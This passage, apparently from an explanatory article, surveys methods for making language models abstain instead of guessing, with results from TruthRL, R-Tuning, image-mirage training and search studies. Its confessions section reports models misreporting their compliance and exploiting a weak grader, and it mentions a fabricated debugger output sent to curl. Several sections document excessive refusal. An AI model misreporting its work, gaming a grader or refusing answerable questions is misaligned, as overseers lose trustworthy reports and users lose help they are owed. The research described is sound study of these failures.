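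This method does not teach a model to abstain, so a model could still name a stranger's birthday with a stated confidence of 1/365. The user or the surrounding software then has to decide which answers to ignore.

### Rewarding abstention above error

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. OpenAI's proposed scoring scheme sets the same one-point penalty for a wrong answer when the confidence threshold is 50%.

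The training method samples a group of replies to each question and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, a right-or-wrong reward scores them all the same, so the model learns nothing from that group. The three-level reward scores the abstentions higher, so the model learns to favour them. If the group also contains a right answer, that answer scores highest and abstention becomes less likely.

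The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on a test of factual questions for which the model also received retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-level reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Per hundred questions, models trained with the three-level reward gave about 20 fewer wrong answers and about 4 fewer right answers than models trained with the right-or-wrong reward. The drop in right answers was sometimes larger. When a Qwen model had to answer from memory, its wrong answers fell from 48.1% to 8.7%, but its right answers also fell, from 30.6% to 24.9%.

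Another method, R-Tuning, trains the model on example answers instead of using a reward. In Wei and colleagues' version, the example answer was "I don't know" for every question the model had got wrong in all 256 attempts. This reduced wrong answers to factual questions, but the model also began to abstain on many questions it could have answered. It abstained on 91.3% of a set of school mathematics problems, and its accuracy on them fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The model trained with the three-level reward answered 84.6% of the same problems correctly.

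### Turning detection into abstention

Some reasoning models detect that a premise is missing and answer anyway. Gu and colleagues tried to prevent this with a method called Judge-Then-Solve. The model must first write a verdict on whether the question contains enough information. If the verdict is "unanswerable", it must stop reasoning and abstain. They taught the model this format with 1,091 example replies, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct replies that matched the verdict.

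Abstention on incomplete questions rose from 18.6% to 88.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 21.1% to 72.4% for a Qwen model. When the models detected that information was missing, they now abstained more than 99% of the time, so nearly all the remaining failures occurred when they didn't detect it. Replies to these questions also shrank from more than 2,600 tokens to about 350, because the models stopped trying to solve them.

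The training reduced accuracy on complete questions from 91.8% to 86.8% for the DeepSeek model and from 97.5% to 93.4% for the Qwen model. If fewer than about 7% of questions were incomplete, the training would reduce the total number of correct replies for both models. It could still be worthwhile then if an invented answer does more harm than a needless refusal.

The reward also deducted a point for abstaining on a complete question, but nothing for answering it wrongly. So it encouraged the model to abstain when a premise was missing, but not when a complete question was too hard.

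### Training on absent images

To reduce mirages, the training examples have to include missing and mismatched images. Ahmed and colleagues retrained one Qwen model several times to test which examples mattered. Training on only valid images raised the mirage rate on blank and wrong images from 44.7% to 96.4%. Adding blank images eliminated mirages on blank images, but the model still answered 91.6% of questions when given a wrong image of the same kind as the correct one, such as a different patient's X-ray.

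The full method used blank images and both related and unrelated wrong images. Across four training runs of the Qwen model, mirages fell on average from 73.9% to 0.4% on blank images, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on related wrong images. The model can recognise a blank image without reading the question, but to notice that a related image is the wrong one, it has to compare the image's details with the question.

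The refusal rate on valid images rose from 2.6% to 14.8% on average, and ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across runs that followed the same recipe. A different model refused 44.3% of questions about valid images in one run. A developer would therefore have to measure this rate again after every training run.

The next table compares one of the Qwen training runs with remedies that do not retrain the model. SigLIP, a separate program that measures how well an image matches a text, blocked answers when the match was poor.

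| Remedy | Mirages on blank or wrong images | Refusals on valid images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Instruction to abstain | 7.0% | 38.0% |
| Model first judges whether the image fits the question | 0.8% | 71.4% |
| SigLIP check | 6.0% | 25.8% |
| Training | 6.0% | 29.2% |
| Training, then making refusal less likely | 10.3% | 10.0% |

The SigLIP check and the training had similar error rates. The trained model correctly answered 45.4% of questions about valid images, compared with 38.4% with the SigLIP check and 55.2% for the original model. For the last row, the researchers lowered the probability of the token that begins a refusal, which shows that developers can still adjust the balance between answering and refusing after training.

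### Confessions

The methods so far change the answer itself, but OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to get an honest report about an answer that may not be honest. After the model has answered, a system message prompts it to write a "confession" that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. Since the confession never affects the reward for the answer, a model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated.

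OpenAI tried confessions with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the first count was wrong. It wrote in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, not just those in which it broke an instruction. If it had broken instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

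Almost all the misses occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not recognised its mistake. Confessions should therefore work better for an agent that skipped the tests than for a model that attributes a famous paper to the wrong researcher. A model can also confess to a violation that never happened.

OpenAI also trained a model with a weak grader that the model could fool. The model's answers increasingly exploited the grader's weaknesses, but its confessions became more accurate, even though an equally weak grader scored them. OpenAI suggests that an honest account backed by evidence is easier to produce than a false one that convinces a grader. The experiments were small, and OpenAI describes the method as a proof of concept. A confession does not prevent the false report, so someone still has to read the confession or write software that acts on it.

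### Instructions that permit abstention

Users can tell a model to check for missing information, even though they can't retrain it. Gu and colleagues tested a prompt that told models to verify first that they had everything they needed and, if not, to state what was missing. With the prompt, the DeepSeek model abstained on 52.7% of incomplete questions, up from 18.6%, and the Qwen model on 65.8%, up from 21.1%. Accuracy on complete questions fell by about three points. The prompt achieved roughly half of the training's improvement for DeepSeek and most of it for Qwen, with almost no effort from the user.

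*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* showed that permission to abstain was not always enough for five reasoning models. The researchers then monitored the models' activations with a probe and intervened to encourage abstention when it detected signs that a problem was unanswerable. Abstention on these problems rose from 17–54% to 61–78% across the models. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 points, and rose slightly for one model. However, the method requires access to a model's activations, which most users of commercial chatbots don't have.

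### Escape values and broken software

A required form can override an instruction to abstain. Usman recommends an escape value for every required field with fixed choices, but most of the models he tested often ignored it. Developers should therefore test the form on inputs known to lack the answer before relying on it.

Honest refusals can also break software. If a model explains in prose why it rejects the form, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did, a program that expects a completed form may crash. Usman calls this the "refusal tax". Of the combinations of model and form he tested on social media posts, only GPT-5.5 with escape values never invented an answer or broke the form.

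Developers can make an AI system's refusals less disruptive by defining a format that the program using its output can read, such as a status of "insufficient data" with a reason. The program can then pass the case to a person instead of crashing or storing an invented value.

### Supplying context and searching for it

The best remedy is often to supply the missing information, as Usman did when he added transcripts to the customer support tickets. This works only if the added material contains the answer, and retrieved documents often don't.

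In Wei and colleagues' test, retrieved documents raised the untrained Llama model's share of right answers from 40.1% to 48.8% but lowered its share of wrong answers only from 44.5% to 43.5%. Most of the new right answers replaced abstentions. Retrieval helped the Qwen model more, lowering its average share of wrong answers over four tests from 61.4% to 46.5%.

Search can make a model worse at recognising that a question has no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave nine models 1,188 questions with and without a search tool. Half of the questions were unanswerable, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" With search, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. A combined measure of the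 text and searches used per correct reply doubled.

Much of the decline in abstention came from one small model, Hermes3-3B. For the other eight, correct abstention fell by only about 2.5 points on average. But when Xie and colleagues let OpenAI's o4-mini search up to 19 times, its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches, while its abstention on unanswerable ones kept getting worse.

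A search engine usually finds something related to a query, even when no answer exists. A page about tigers and a page about eggs could both look useful for a question about tigers' eggs. Models abstained much more often when the retrieved text contained direct evidence against an answer, such as a statement that the fact is unknown. Builders could therefore have a system search both for an answer and for evidence that the question's premise is false.

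### Checking whether the information is sufficient

A system can also check whether it has enough information before it answers. The simplest way is to ask a model whether the text is sufficient. Jain and Garimella instead asked a small model five times per question what information was missing. Their software selected the most typical of the five claims, and GPT-4o checked whether that information was absent from the text. If GPT-4o found it, the system judged the text sufficient.

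This method was more accurate than the simple question on nine of eleven datasets. On questions about BBC articles, accuracy rose from 63.9% to 78.8%. But it fell from 82.9% to 69.5% on another dataset, and from 78.1% to 57.6% on FaithEval, whose texts are relevant but lack the needed fact. The system therefore wrongly approved about 42% of those texts. This mixed result may be because GPT-4o could accept reasonable inferences as evidence, which helps with questions that require inference but may hide a missing fact.

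The check requires five short replies and a sixth step for verification before the system begins to answer. That may be worthwhile for a medical question, but probably not for most casual ones.

### Demonstrations for fault reports

The best check on a reported fault is often a reproducible demonstration, such as an input or a small program that makes the fault appear. The person who receives the report tries it on the original code. If a function correctly returns the larger of two numbers, no input will make it return the smaller, so a model that reports this bug cannot produce a working demonstration of it. The evidence comes from the program's behaviour instead of the model's explanation. Jin and Chen's filter applied the same principle by running the original program and the proposed fix on the same tests.

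Someone other than the model has to run the demonstration, because a model can invent the output, as in the fake debugger session sent to curl. The test must also be correct. For example, correct code can fail a test that expects sorted results when nobody specified sorting.

Requiring a demonstration also hides some real bugs, because those that depend on precise timing or unusual hardware are hard to reproduce. The imaginary reviewer checks 1,000 functions, finds 9 of the 10 bugs and raises about 50 false alarms. If the requirement removed 95% of the false alarms but also 2 of the 9 correct reports, about three-quarters of the remaining reports would be correct, up from 15%, but the reviewer would miss 3 bugs instead of 1.

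A working demonstration proves that a program misbehaves, but not that the fault is a vulnerability. Suppose a program crashes when its configuration file contains a badly formed line. Anyone can reproduce the crash, but an attacker who can edit that file may already control the computer. To decide whether the fault is a vulnerability, a maintainer has to work out who can supply the input and what they would gain. curl's team had to make this judgment for most of the OSS-Scanner findings, and a demonstration would not have settled it.

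### Choosing a confidence threshold

A needless refusal also costs someone time, so the best confidence threshold depends on the price of an error compared with the price of an abstention. If an error costs *E* and an abstention costs *A*, an answer with probability *p* of being right costs (1 − *p*)*E* on average. The system should answer if this is less than *A*, which means:

*p* > 1 − *A*/*E*

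Suppose a company's assistant receives 100 questions. Its chance of answering correctly is 95% for each of 60 questions, 70% for each of another 20, and 30% for each of the last 20. When it declines to answer, an employee finds the answer at a cost of €5. The table shows the expected total cost of each policy if an error costs one of four amounts, with the cheapest policy in bold.

| Policy | Errors | Abstentions | Error costs €6 | Error costs €10 | Error costs €50 | Error costs €500 |
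|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 23 | 0 | **€138** | €230 | €1,150 | €11,500 |
| Answer if at least 50% sure | 9 | 20 | €154 | **€190** | €550 | €4,600 |
| Answer if at least 90% sure | 3 | 40 | €218 | €230 | **€350** | €1,700 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 100 | €500 | €500 | €500 | **€500** |

The company should let the assistant guess if an error costs barely more than an abstention. If an error costs €500, the assistant would need to be more than 99% sure, so the employee should answer everything. This assumes that the assistant's confidence is accurate.

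The same trade-off applies to rewards in training. Wei and colleagues tested rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 points for abstaining, which in theory set confidence thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75% for answering. As the reward increased, wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%, while abstentions rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%.

They concluded that a reward of 0 was best and that the higher reward caused excessive abstention. But they measured success as right answers minus wrong ones. By that measure, an error is exactly twice as bad as an abstention. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 prevented 3.6 errors and added 9.7 abstentions per hundred questions. That is worthwhile if an error is more than about 2.7 times as bad as an abstention, as it probably is when a lawyer is looking for precedents to cite in court.
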